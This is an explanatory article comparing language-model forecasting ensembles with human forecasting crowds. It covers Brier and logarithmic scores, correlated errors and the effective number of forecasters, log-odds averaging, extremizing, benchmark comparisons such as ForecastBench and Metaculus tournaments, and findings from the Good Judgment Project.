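# Language-model ensembles and human forecasting crowds: accuracy, correlated errors and forecasts of AI progress

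## What is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

A forecasting crowd is a group of people who each estimate the probability of the same future event, and whose estimates an organiser combines into one. An LLM ensemble combines several forecasts from large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude), which may come from different models or from repeated runs of one. The combined forecast is called the aggregate. In human crowds, the aggregate is usually more accurate than most of the contributors because their separate mistakes partly cancel, though mistakes they all share do not. Whether an ensemble can stand in for a human crowd therefore depends largely on how much of their error the models share.

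Such a substitute would be useful for forecasting AI progress. Policymakers would like early warning of AI capability milestones (checkable events, such as a machine first doing a certain type of task), and the usual way to get it is to ask experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly surveys, spending a median of 44 minutes on each. The panel answered its second survey between 18 August and 15 September 2025, and the results came out on 10 November. Hiring a team of proven forecasters instead costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Software is quicker, and in a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, bots had ninety minutes for each question, at any hour of the day or night, while human professionals had three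 days.

### A question that can be scored

A binary forecasting question has two possible answers, a date, and rules that settle which answer is right. A forecast that AI will "transform mathematics" cannot be scored because it has no date or rules. One LEAP question is whether AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by a given year. These are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

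The forecasts depend heavily on how the question defines its terms, which Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster who works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. "Solved" means that the Clay Institute has accepted the solution, which it does only after waiting at least two years from publication. "Substantially assist" means that five specialists would agree the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without it. Mayland gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 figure is so low almost entirely because of the two-year wait.

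On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The prize money is still unclaimed (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). Under the two-year rule the Clay Institute cannot accept the solution before September 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve No. Mayland's 2% forecast will score very well, but anyone who read it as a forecast of what AI would be able to do by 2027 was badly misled.

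### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. With $p_i$ for the stated probability of Yes on question $i$, and $o_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, also averaged over questions. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

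This example uses two real questions and three invented forecasters. The first question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), had a deadline of July 2025 and resolved No. The second is whether AI would solve such a problem during 2026, judged by the mathematics rather than the award of the prize, and its answer is Yes.

| Forecaster | By July 2025 (No) | During 2026 (Yes) | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
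|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 5% | 0.451 | −1.50 |
| Ben | 10% | 40% | 0.185 | −0.51 |
| Chloe | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | −0.69 |

Ana's Brier score is the average of $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ and $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. Her logarithmic score is the average of $\ln 0.99 = -0.01$ and $\ln 0.05 = -3.00$. She was nearly perfect once and very wrong once, and under either rule she ends up behind Chloe, who committed herself to nothing. (Her 5% is realistic. By Alexander's account, that is what top human and AI forecasters gave the 2026 event a few months before it happened.)

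The two rules treat extreme forecasts differently. If Ana had said 0.1% for 2026 instead of 5%, her Brier score on that question would have risen only from 0.90 to 0.998, since it cannot exceed 1. Her logarithmic score, which has no lower limit, would have dropped from −3.0 to −6.9. A forecaster who sometimes gives a 0.1% chance to things that happen can therefore look tolerable under the Brier rule but terrible under the logarithmic rule.

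Both rules are "proper", which means that honesty is the best strategy. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but states $p$. The Brier score she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

and this is smallest when $p = q$. The leftover term $q(1-q)$ is the uncertainty of the event itself. That term is also why Brier scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare: 0.10 may be poor on easy questions and superb on hard ones. The Metaculus tournaments get around this with a relative score. On a question that resolves Yes, a bot team's head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of its probability divided by the human team's. If the bots say 60%, the people say 50% and the event happens, the bots gain 18 points.

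### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts, so that those she puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is useful, but it is a weaker property than accuracy. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, 33% of the binary questions resolved Yes. A program that answered 33% to every one of them would have been perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would have been 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, because it could not distinguish the events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

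Calibration also takes many questions to establish. If someone says 70% on twelve questions, anything from about six to eleven Yes outcomes is compatible with good calibration. There are too few landmark AI milestones for such a test, so a claim that a person or system is well calibrated usually rests on questions about other things, like elections and petrol prices.

### Mean and median

The two simplest aggregates are the mean and the median, which is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted. On the July 2025 question, Ana, Ben and Chloe have a mean of 20% and a median of 10%. On the 2026 question, the mean is 32% and the median is 40%. Chloe's 50% on the July question raises the mean, but the median would be the same if she had said 90%. People who prefer the median usually do so because outliers have little effect on it. Metaculus uses the median for binary questions.

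The mean's Brier score over the two questions is 0.254. The three individual scores average 0.295, and a mean forecast never scores worse than the average of its members' scores. It can score worse than particular members, and here it does worse than Ben and slightly worse than Chloe. The median does much better, at 0.185, but only because Ben's forecast happened to be the middle one both times. Aggregates also tend to be too cautious, so some forecasters extremize them, pushing the combined probability away from 50%.

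### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model learns from text that stops at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. Information about anything later must be supplied to it. A model with training data ending in spring 2026 and no search tool would treat Navier–Stokes as an open problem today. Serious forecasting systems therefore retrieve recent news and add it to the prompt.

The cutoff also complicates testing. If testers use past events, the model may have seen the answers in training, or a search may return pages written afterwards. This problem is called contamination. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that models have caught up with people, found contamination plausible in one study because of confusion over cutoff dates and faulty date indexing by Google. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the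 cleanest remedy, which is to ask only questions whose answers do not exist yet. Testers must then wait for the outcomes before they can score the forecasts.

A scaffold is the software around the model that searches, prompts and combines answers. The scaffolds Metaculus runs in-house are very simple. They search the internet, add the results to a prompt of about thirty lines, run the prompt five times and submit an aggregate. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly, so the status quo deserves extra weight.

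Other teams build more elaborate systems, called scaffolds, around the models. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one in which agents search news sources, a supervising agent reconciles conflicting forecasts of the same event, and a statistical step then corrects the final probabilities. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that a good scaffold helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

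Running one prompt several times and averaging the forecasts helps because a model picks its words partly at random, and may arrive at 35% on one run and 50% on the next. Averaging reduces this random variation but not the errors the runs have in common, and five runs of one model share nearly everything, including the training data, the news articles and the instructions. For example, the reminder about the status quo is sound advice on most questions, but it may well be bad advice on AI progress, and if so it biases every run in the same direction.

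### Four comparisons

"AI now forecasts as well as people" can mean at least four things.

Some comparisons are between one system and one person. The Metaculus Cup ranks bots and people individually on the same leaderboard, and de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reproduces the standings of 20 August, with a bot first and people second and third. Many of the better bots average several runs or several models internally, so a single bot's forecast may already combine several forecasts.

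Some comparisons set one model against a crowd. On ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark of model forecasts, Bastani and colleagues compared single models with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in earlier tournaments. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this is unfair, because a crowd's median usually beats the crowd's own members. The objection is right about losses, since a model that loses to the median may still be better than every person in the group. But it also makes a win more impressive, because the median is usually harder to beat than an individual member.

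Comparing an ensemble with a lay crowd involves averaging on both sides. The crowd is made up of unselected people, like the 1,022 members of the public who answered the Millennium question alongside LEAP's experts. Outperforming such a crowd was once a demanding test but no longer is. The public's median forecast ranked second on ForecastBench in 2024 but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025, behind several single models.

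The remaining comparison, between an ensemble and a crowd of superforecasters, is the one that matters to anyone thinking of replacing an expert panel. Murphy and colleagues use "superforecasters" for people who finished a given year in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, the one that the Good Judgment Project made famous, or who have a comparable record on a public site that grew out of it. The Metaculus tournaments, called FutureEval, come close to this design. They compare the median forecast of ten leading bots with the median forecast of ten professionals whom the platform chose for their records. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, so that a bot cannot get into the team through luck on the questions both groups answer.

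The same data can support the conclusion that people still beat bots or that the gap has nearly closed, depending on whether individuals or teams are compared. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot on the same 99 questions, but the professionals as a team led the bot team by only 1.25 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round, and that the team gap was 0.26 points.

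How the human crowd worked also affects the comparison. The superforecasters' numbers on ForecastBench date from July 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they come from individuals "working largely alone, with minimal updating". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the matter, but the date is correct, and the benchmark's organisers concede that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The Metaculus professionals could see one another's forecasts and argue in the comments, so their median is not equivalent to a median of forecasts made in isolation.

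### "Not significantly different" is weaker than "equal"

Several recent studies failed to find a difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading system is "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41. Roughly, if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy, but they may also be consistent with a modest human lead, and a small or noisy enough test can miss even a large difference.

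In the last quarter of 2024, the bot team in the Metaculus contest trailed the professionals by 8.9 points per question. The difference was not significant, because its 95% confidence interval (−18.8 to +1) included zero. This did not show that the two teams were equally accurate, and in the next two rounds the bots lost by 17.7 and 20.0 points, both significant differences.

To show that two teams are equally accurate, a tester has to decide in advance how large a gap can be without mattering, then show that the plausible range lies within that margin. For spring 2026 the range was −4.87 to +2.37. The two teams therefore count as equivalent with a margin of five points either way but not with a margin of three, because the bots could be almost five points behind. A gap of that size amounts to putting about 5% less probability on what actually happened. Metaculus warns that its result "should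 not be confused with a tie".

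## What the mathematics says about averaging forecasters who share errors

The mean forecast of Ana, Ben and Chloe had a better Brier score than their individual forecasts had on average. A little algebra gives the exact size of the gap and shows how much of the benefit remains when forecasters make the same mistakes.

### The crowd's error and the members' spread

Write $p_i$ for member $i$'s forecast of a single event, $\bar p$ for the mean of all $n$ forecasts, and $o$ for the outcome, 1 or 0. Each member's error is the member's distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the outcome:

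$$p_i - o = (p_i - \bar p) + (\bar p - o).$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term contains the average of $p_i - \bar p$, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. Rearranging what is left gives

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The crowd's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) used this equation to study groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They called the spread "ambiguity", so machine-learning researchers know the equation as the ambiguity decomposition. The social scientist Scott Page popularised it for groups of people as the "diversity prediction theorem" in his book *The Difference*.

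On the 2026 Millennium question, the three forecasts were 5%, 40% and 50%, and the event happened. The average squared error was 0.504 and the spread was 0.037, so the mean forecast had a squared error of 0.467. On the July 2025 question, the average squared error was 0.087, and subtracting the spread of 0.045 removed about half of it.

The spread of the forecasts cannot be negative, so the error of their mean is never larger than their average error. If all the forecasters agree, the spread is zero and averaging does not reduce the error. Krogh and Vedelsby remark that a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

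The spread does not depend on the outcome $o$, so anyone can calculate it before the event is decided. The members' average error is at least as large as the spread, because the crowd's own error cannot be negative. Widely scattered forecasts therefore guarantee that the members are badly wrong on average, but agreement does not guarantee accuracy. If twelve models all forecast 10%, they may all be right or all be making the same mistake, and the spread is zero in both cases.

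### Why this is no proof that diversity helps

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of Page's mathematical arguments for diversity, calls the diversity prediction theorem trivial and empty. "Trivial" is fair, given how short the proof is. The more serious mistake is to assume from the equation that one can increase the spread of the forecasts without changing their average error.

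If three forecasters all say 70% and the event happens, the crowd's squared error is 0.09. If one of them had said 10% instead, the spread would rise from zero to 0.08, but the average error would rise from 0.09 to 0.33 and the crowd's error from 0.09 to 0.25. The equation holds in both cases, but the more diverse group is much less accurate.

Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that more disagreement improves an ensemble if it comes "while not increasing individual generalization errors", and their experiment shows how hard that condition is to meet. They trained five networks to imitate a simple square wave from 200 examples, withholding a different batch of examples from each network to make them disagree. Networks with less training data tend to be worse individually, but they hoped the extra disagreement would more than compensate. With 40 examples withheld from each network, the ensemble's error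 was the same as with none withheld. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes reduced the error and sometimes increased it.

The identity is correct, but a causal claim about diversity needs evidence from outside it. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) defines the useful kind of diversity as weakly correlated errors, not just spread among the estimates. Applying that definition requires a model of where the errors come from.

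### Outcome noise, shared bias and the rest

Let $\theta$ be the true probability of the event, meaning the forecast of an ideal forecaster who has all the available evidence. Suppose each member's forecast is

$$p_i = \theta + b + e_i.$$

Here $b$ is a bias that all members share, such as guessing five points too high. Member $i$'s remaining error, $e_i$, averages zero over many questions and has variance $s^2$. Any two members' remaining errors have correlation $r$. If $r = 0$, these errors are uncorrelated, and if $r = 1$, they are identical on every question.

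The mean forecast is then $\theta + b + \bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the average of the $e_i$. Its variance comes from $n$ terms of size $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ cross terms of size $rs^2$, all divided by $n^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right].$$

The outcome itself varies around $\theta$ with variance $\theta(1-\theta)$, and the forecasters' errors have no bearing on how the event turns out. Adding the pieces gives the expected Brier score of the mean:

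$$\text{expected Brier} = \underbrace{\theta(1-\theta)}_{\text{outcome noise}} + \underbrace{b^2}_{\text{shared bias}} + \underbrace{s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]}_{\text{remaining error}}.$$

Only the $(1-r)/n$ part shrinks as the crowd grows. An infinitely large crowd still has the outcome noise, the squared bias and $s^2r$, the part of the remaining error that members share. An organiser can estimate a constant bias from a long enough record and subtract it. But the shared error changes direction from question to question, for example because every member read the same misleading article, so there is no fixed amount to subtract.

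If an event has a true probability of 30% and forecasters have a shared bias of five points and individual errors of about 15 points ($s^2 = 0.0225$), a single forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.235. Averaging twelve forecasters lowers the expected score to 0.219 when $r = 0.2$ and to 0.231 when $r = 0.8$. Outcome noise that nobody can remove accounts for 0.21 of every score. Averaging removes about two thirds of the single forecaster's other 0.025 in the low-correlation group, and about one sixth in the high-correlation group. Small differences in Brier scores can therefore reflect large differences in skill.

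The weak point of the model is $\theta$, the "true" probability. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) object that its existence is philosophically disputable and that, even if it exists, they find it hard to believe that forecasters observe it with independent noise. The model treats forecasters as applying the same procedure to the same data and making numerous small mistakes. This describes five runs of the same language model on the same prompt rather well, but it describes a human crowd poorly because its members know different things. For people, the formula is best read as describing how errors add up, without explaining why they occur.

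### How many independent forecasters a crowd is worth

A group of $m$ independent forecasters has an error variance of $s^2/m$. To find the independent group that matches a correlated crowd of $n$, set the two variances equal:

$$\frac{s^2}{m} = s^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

This $m$ is the effective number of forecasters. As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches but never exceeds $1/r$. A crowd whose errors correlate at 0.2 is equivalent to fewer than five independent forecasters, however many people join.

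| Members | Error correlation $r$ | Effective number | Share of $s^2$ that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 8% |
| 12 | 0.2 | 3.75 | 27% |
| 12 | 0.8 | 1.22 | 82% |
| 925 | 0.2 | 4.98 | 20% |
| 925 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 80% |

The first direct contest between an LLM ensemble and a human crowd compared 12 models with 925 people. At a correlation of 0.2, adding 913 forecasters to a group of 12 raises the effective number of forecasters by little more than one. Halving the correlation to 0.1 and keeping the group at 12 would raise it more, to 5.7.

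Clemen and Winkler (1985) established this way of thinking about experts in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showing that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". The result surprised people enough that Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) offered another intuitive explanation in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*.

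The effective number doesn't account for how accurate the members are, which matters a great deal when comparing people with models. For example, people might have an error variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.2, while models have an error variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.8. The average of 925 people would then have an error variance of 0.0080, and the average of twelve models 0.0082. The two nearly tie because the people, whose individual forecasts are worse, gain much more from averaging. A tie between an ensemble and a crowd is therefore no evidence that the two work in the same way, and adding models would not necessarily put the ensemble ahead.

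In real crowds, the correlation varies from pair to pair. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, proved that the formula still gives the average error of groups of any size if one uses the average variance and, as the correlation, the average covariance divided by that variance. They applied it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of about 40 economists with data going back to 1968. The correlation was 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. For growth in the next quarter, averaging five economists' forecasts cut the mean squared error by 16%, and averaging fifteen cut it by 18%. Most of the gain comes from the first five to ten. These figures describe a typical group, and the best and worst groups of five can differ widely.

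A published correlation may not be the right one to use in the formula for the effective number of forecasters. The economists' figures compare forecasts with what actually happened, so they include shocks that no economist could have foreseen and that affected every forecast alike. Chance has the same effect on yes-or-no questions. Suppose every event has a true probability of 30%, and two forecasters make independent errors of about 15 percentage points. Their errors around the true probability have a correlation of zero, but their errors measured against the outcomes have a correlation of 0.90, because both forecasts are compared with the same random outcomes. A researcher who used 0.90 for $r$ would conclude that averaging the two forecasts is nearly useless, when it would halve their avoidable squared error.

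Other studies report the correlation between forecasts rather than between their errors. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages, with an average correlation of 0.60. Forecasts can be correlated because they are accurate, since two perfect forecasters would have perfectly correlated forecasts and no errors.

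Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts agree. Each expert forms an opinion as a weighted average of the available cues (test results, past prices and so on) plus some random noise. Opinions become more alike when the cues are correlated and when the experts weight them similarly, and less alike when there is more noise. Adding noise lowers the correlation but doesn't improve the average, because it only adds error that averaging then has to remove. Increasing the randomness in a language model's word choices could likewise make its repeated forecasts less correlated without reducing the error they share.

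### When a weaker forecaster helps

Because correlation matters so much, the best addition to a group may not be the best forecaster available. Let Ben have an error variance of 1, and let Dan have 1.5, which is 50% more. They have no bias, and their errors have correlation $r$. The error variance of their equal average is

$$\frac{1 + 1.5 + 2r\sqrt{1.5}}{4}.$$

The average of Ben's and Dan's forecasts has a lower variance than Ben's own, which is 1, only if the correlation between their errors, $r$, is below about 0.61. At $r = 0.2$ the average has a variance of 0.75, a quarter less than Ben's. At $r = 0.8$ it has a variance of 1.11, so Ben would do better alone.

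Eve is exactly as accurate as Ben, but her errors correlate with his at 0.8, so averaging their forecasts gives a variance of 0.90. Dan is a better partner for Ben than Eve is when his errors correlate with Ben's at 0.2, even though he is a worse forecaster than Eve.

The limit of 0.61 applies when one strong forecaster and one weaker one are weighted equally. If Dan joins two forecasters of Ben's quality, and every pair has the same correlation, he improves their equally weighted average only when that correlation is below about 0.42. If Ben combines his forecasts with Dan's alone but gives Dan a smaller weight, Dan can help as long as their correlation is below about 0.82. Above that, Dan's best weight is zero or negative. Krogh and Vedelsby similarly noted that a neural network can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the others in an ensemble, that the ensemble should ignore it. Choosing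 such weights requires estimating each forecaster's accuracy and correlations with the others, and a short record gives poor estimates.

A recent test with language models fits the pattern. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament and five models, one specially trained for forecasting. They tried every combination of five forecasts from these models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination used four models. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since each could largely replace the other.

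This result is only suggestive. Aitchison and colleagues picked the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, which biases its score upward, and they gave no confidence intervals. They also measured how much the models' forecasts differed, which is related to how correlated their errors were but not the same. Measuring how strongly models' errors correlate in general requires larger studies.

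### Averaging in log-odds

The ordinary mean treats the step from 50% to 51% like the step from 98% to 99%. In terms of evidence these are very different, because getting from 98% to 99% means halving the chance of being wrong. Log-odds respect this. The odds of an event are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2, 99% has 4.6 and 99.9% has 6.9. To average in log-odds, convert each forecast, take the mean and convert back:

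$$\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad p_{\text{log-odds}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}.$$

For Ana, Ben and Chloe, averaging the log-odds gives 9% on the July 2025 question and 25% on the 2026 question, compared with ordinary means of 20% and 32%. Ana's forecasts of 1% and 5% have more influence on the log-odds average than on the mean, which made the combined forecast more accurate on the July question but less accurate on the 2026 one. Over both questions, the log-odds average has a Brier score of 0.288, worse than the mean's 0.254.

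In its favour, log-odds averaging suits the logarithmic score in the same way that the ordinary mean suits the Brier score. Aitchison and colleagues cite a general theory that extends the ambiguity decomposition to other scores, including this one. For yes-or-no questions the result is short enough to show here. Let $G_1$ be the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for Yes, and $G_0$ the geometric mean of their probabilities for No. Douven points out that the log-odds average equals $G_1/(G_1+G_0)$. If the event happens, its logarithmic score is therefore

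$$\ln p_{\text{log-odds}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i - \ln(G_1+G_0),$$

and if it doesn't happen, the same last term appears. $G_1 + G_0$ is at most 1, so the last term is a bonus, which grows as the members disagree and is zero when they are unanimous. On the 2026 question the members' average logarithmic score was −1.535, the bonus was 0.135, and the aggregate scored −1.400.

The case against averaging log-odds is that one reckless forecaster can dominate the result. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of combining 10% with 0.0000000001%. The ordinary mean is 5%, while the log-odds average is about one in three million. That is reasonable if the extreme forecaster has nearly conclusive evidence, but ridiculous if she was careless. A forecast of exactly 0% has log-odds of minus infinity and would override all the others. Satopää and colleagues avoided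 this in their data by changing 0% to 0.1% and 100% to 99.9% before combining.

### When to extremize

Extremizing, in its usual form, multiplies the log-odds of the aggregate by a factor $a$ greater than 1. In terms of probabilities,

$$p_{\text{ext}} = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}.$$

With $a = 2$, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%, 30% becomes 16%, and 50% stays where it is.

A combined forecast should sometimes be more confident than any individual forecast, as an example from Satopää and colleagues shows. A basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and Ana sees heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so Ana should say there is a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. Ben also sees heads and gives the same forecast. The best combined forecast is still 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but it is 4/5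 if they watched separate flips of the same coin, because the coin has then landed heads twice.

The ordinary mean, the median and the log-odds average all give 2/3 in both cases. With separate flips, each forecaster is 13 points below the answer that their joint evidence supports. Averaging cannot reduce this error because both forecasters share it. Its direction is known, however, so extremizing by a factor of 2 corrects it, turning odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. After a single flip, the same factor would add a 13-point error to a correct average. The organiser cannot tell from the two forecasts which case applies, and so has to know where the forecasters got their evidence.

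*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons for extremizing. The more important is that each person hedges because she knows she has seen only part of the evidence, and averaging keeps the hedging even though the group as a whole has seen more. The other is that random errors pull the mean towards 50%, because someone whose considered view is 97% can err by at most three points upwards but by much more downwards. The median avoids this second effect, and arguably the log-odds average does too, but neither removes the hedging.

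How much to extremize depends on how far the evidence overlaps. Satopää and colleagues worked this out for forecasters who each hold the same amount of evidence, of which any two share a fraction $\lambda$, on an event that starts at 50%. If each holds only a small part of the evidence that matters, the best factor (on a scale very similar to log-odds) is close to

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\lambda}.$$

This extremizing factor has the same formula as the effective number of forecasters, with overlapping evidence in place of correlated errors. For twelve members, the factor is nearly 4 if they share 20% of their evidence and about 1.2 if they share 80%. With complete overlap it is 1, which leaves the average unchanged. Teams of superforecasters, who share their findings with one another, often need little or no extremizing.

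Shared evidence can even make the average too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two experts forecast whether a borrower will default, starting with no idea of the default rate. Each looks at two past loans. Ana sees two defaults and says 75%. Ben sees one default and one repayment and says 50%. The average is 62.5%. If they looked at four different loans, the record is three defaults out of four, and the right forecast is 67%, more extreme than the average. If they had one loan in common, it must have been a default, because Ana saw only defaults. The record is then two defaults out of three, and the right forecast is 60%, less extreme than the average, which counts the shared default twice.

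Lichtendahl and colleagues note that models often pick up similar features from their training data, so this is a practical concern for machines too. In the published version of their work, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, their method made the combined forecast less extreme than the average in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. Repeated runs of one language model on the same retrieved articles have nearly the same information, so their agreement is no reason to make the combined forecast more extreme than the average.

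Extremizing moves a forecast away from a starting point, and Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that this point should be the base rate, or how often such events happen, instead of 50%. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence both say 30% for tomorrow. Each one's evidence nearly quadruples the odds of rain, from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 7. Together their evidence multiplies the odds by about fifteen, giving a 62% chance of rain. Extremizing away from 50% with a factor of 2 would instead lower their 30% to 16%, which is the wrong direction. This mistake does the most damage to forecasts of rare events, because they can be far above the base rate and still below 50%.

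Extremizing also does harm when forecasters share a bias. Suppose the true probability is 40% but a common misreading has led every member to say 60%. Doubling the log odds moves the aggregate from 60% to 69%, and its squared distance from the true probability more than doubles, from 0.04 to 0.085. To the organiser, this crowd looks the same as one that reached 60% from many separate pieces of good evidence.

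In practice, organisers usually choose the factor that would have worked best on past questions. This adds a parameter that can be overfitted to past results, and the forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives this as one reason for scepticism. The method also needs past questions with known outcomes. For one-off events, those questions must be about other things, and the factor will be right only if the forecasters' evidence overlapped about as much on those questions as it does on the new one.

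## What human forecasting tournaments found about crowds

Much of the best evidence on how to get accurate forecasts from a group of people comes from a competition funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. From 2011 to 2015, five university-based teams forecast about 500 political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012 and whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose how to combine their answers, and IARPA scored every team by the same rule. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders worked mostly at the University of Pennsylvania.

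The project also used the tournament as an experiment. Researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different ways of working, so they could tell whether a method helped or had merely attracted better forecasters.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions. The first year began with 2,246 people, of whom 1,593 stated probabilities and the rest traded in a prediction market. They were not representative of the public. Everyone needed a university degree and had to complete about two hours of tests, 83% were men, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. The project paid each participant $150 for the year regardless of performance, and the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leader board.

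Some people received no training, while others took a 45-minute course on either probability or imagining scenarios. The probability course taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence. The project also varied whether people worked alone, worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, or joined online teams of up to 25. At the end of the year, the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, became the first superforecasters, and the project put them in five teams of twelve.

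Probability training and teamwork improved accuracy in both years. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs. (A minority of questions had more than two possible answers, which makes the conversion slightly rough.)

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
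|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week, when at least three more weeks of news were available. Some of the superforecasters' advantage could come from picking easier questions, since people chose which ones to answer. But superforecasters also led by a wide margin when Mellers and colleagues compared scores within each question.

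Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that the scores of the top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, did not slip back towards the average in either of the next two years. They should have slipped if the group had mostly been lucky, so forecasting skill is real and fairly stable. It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' lead came from talent, because the project gave them excellent teammates when it selected them, and no comparable group of top performers carried on alone.

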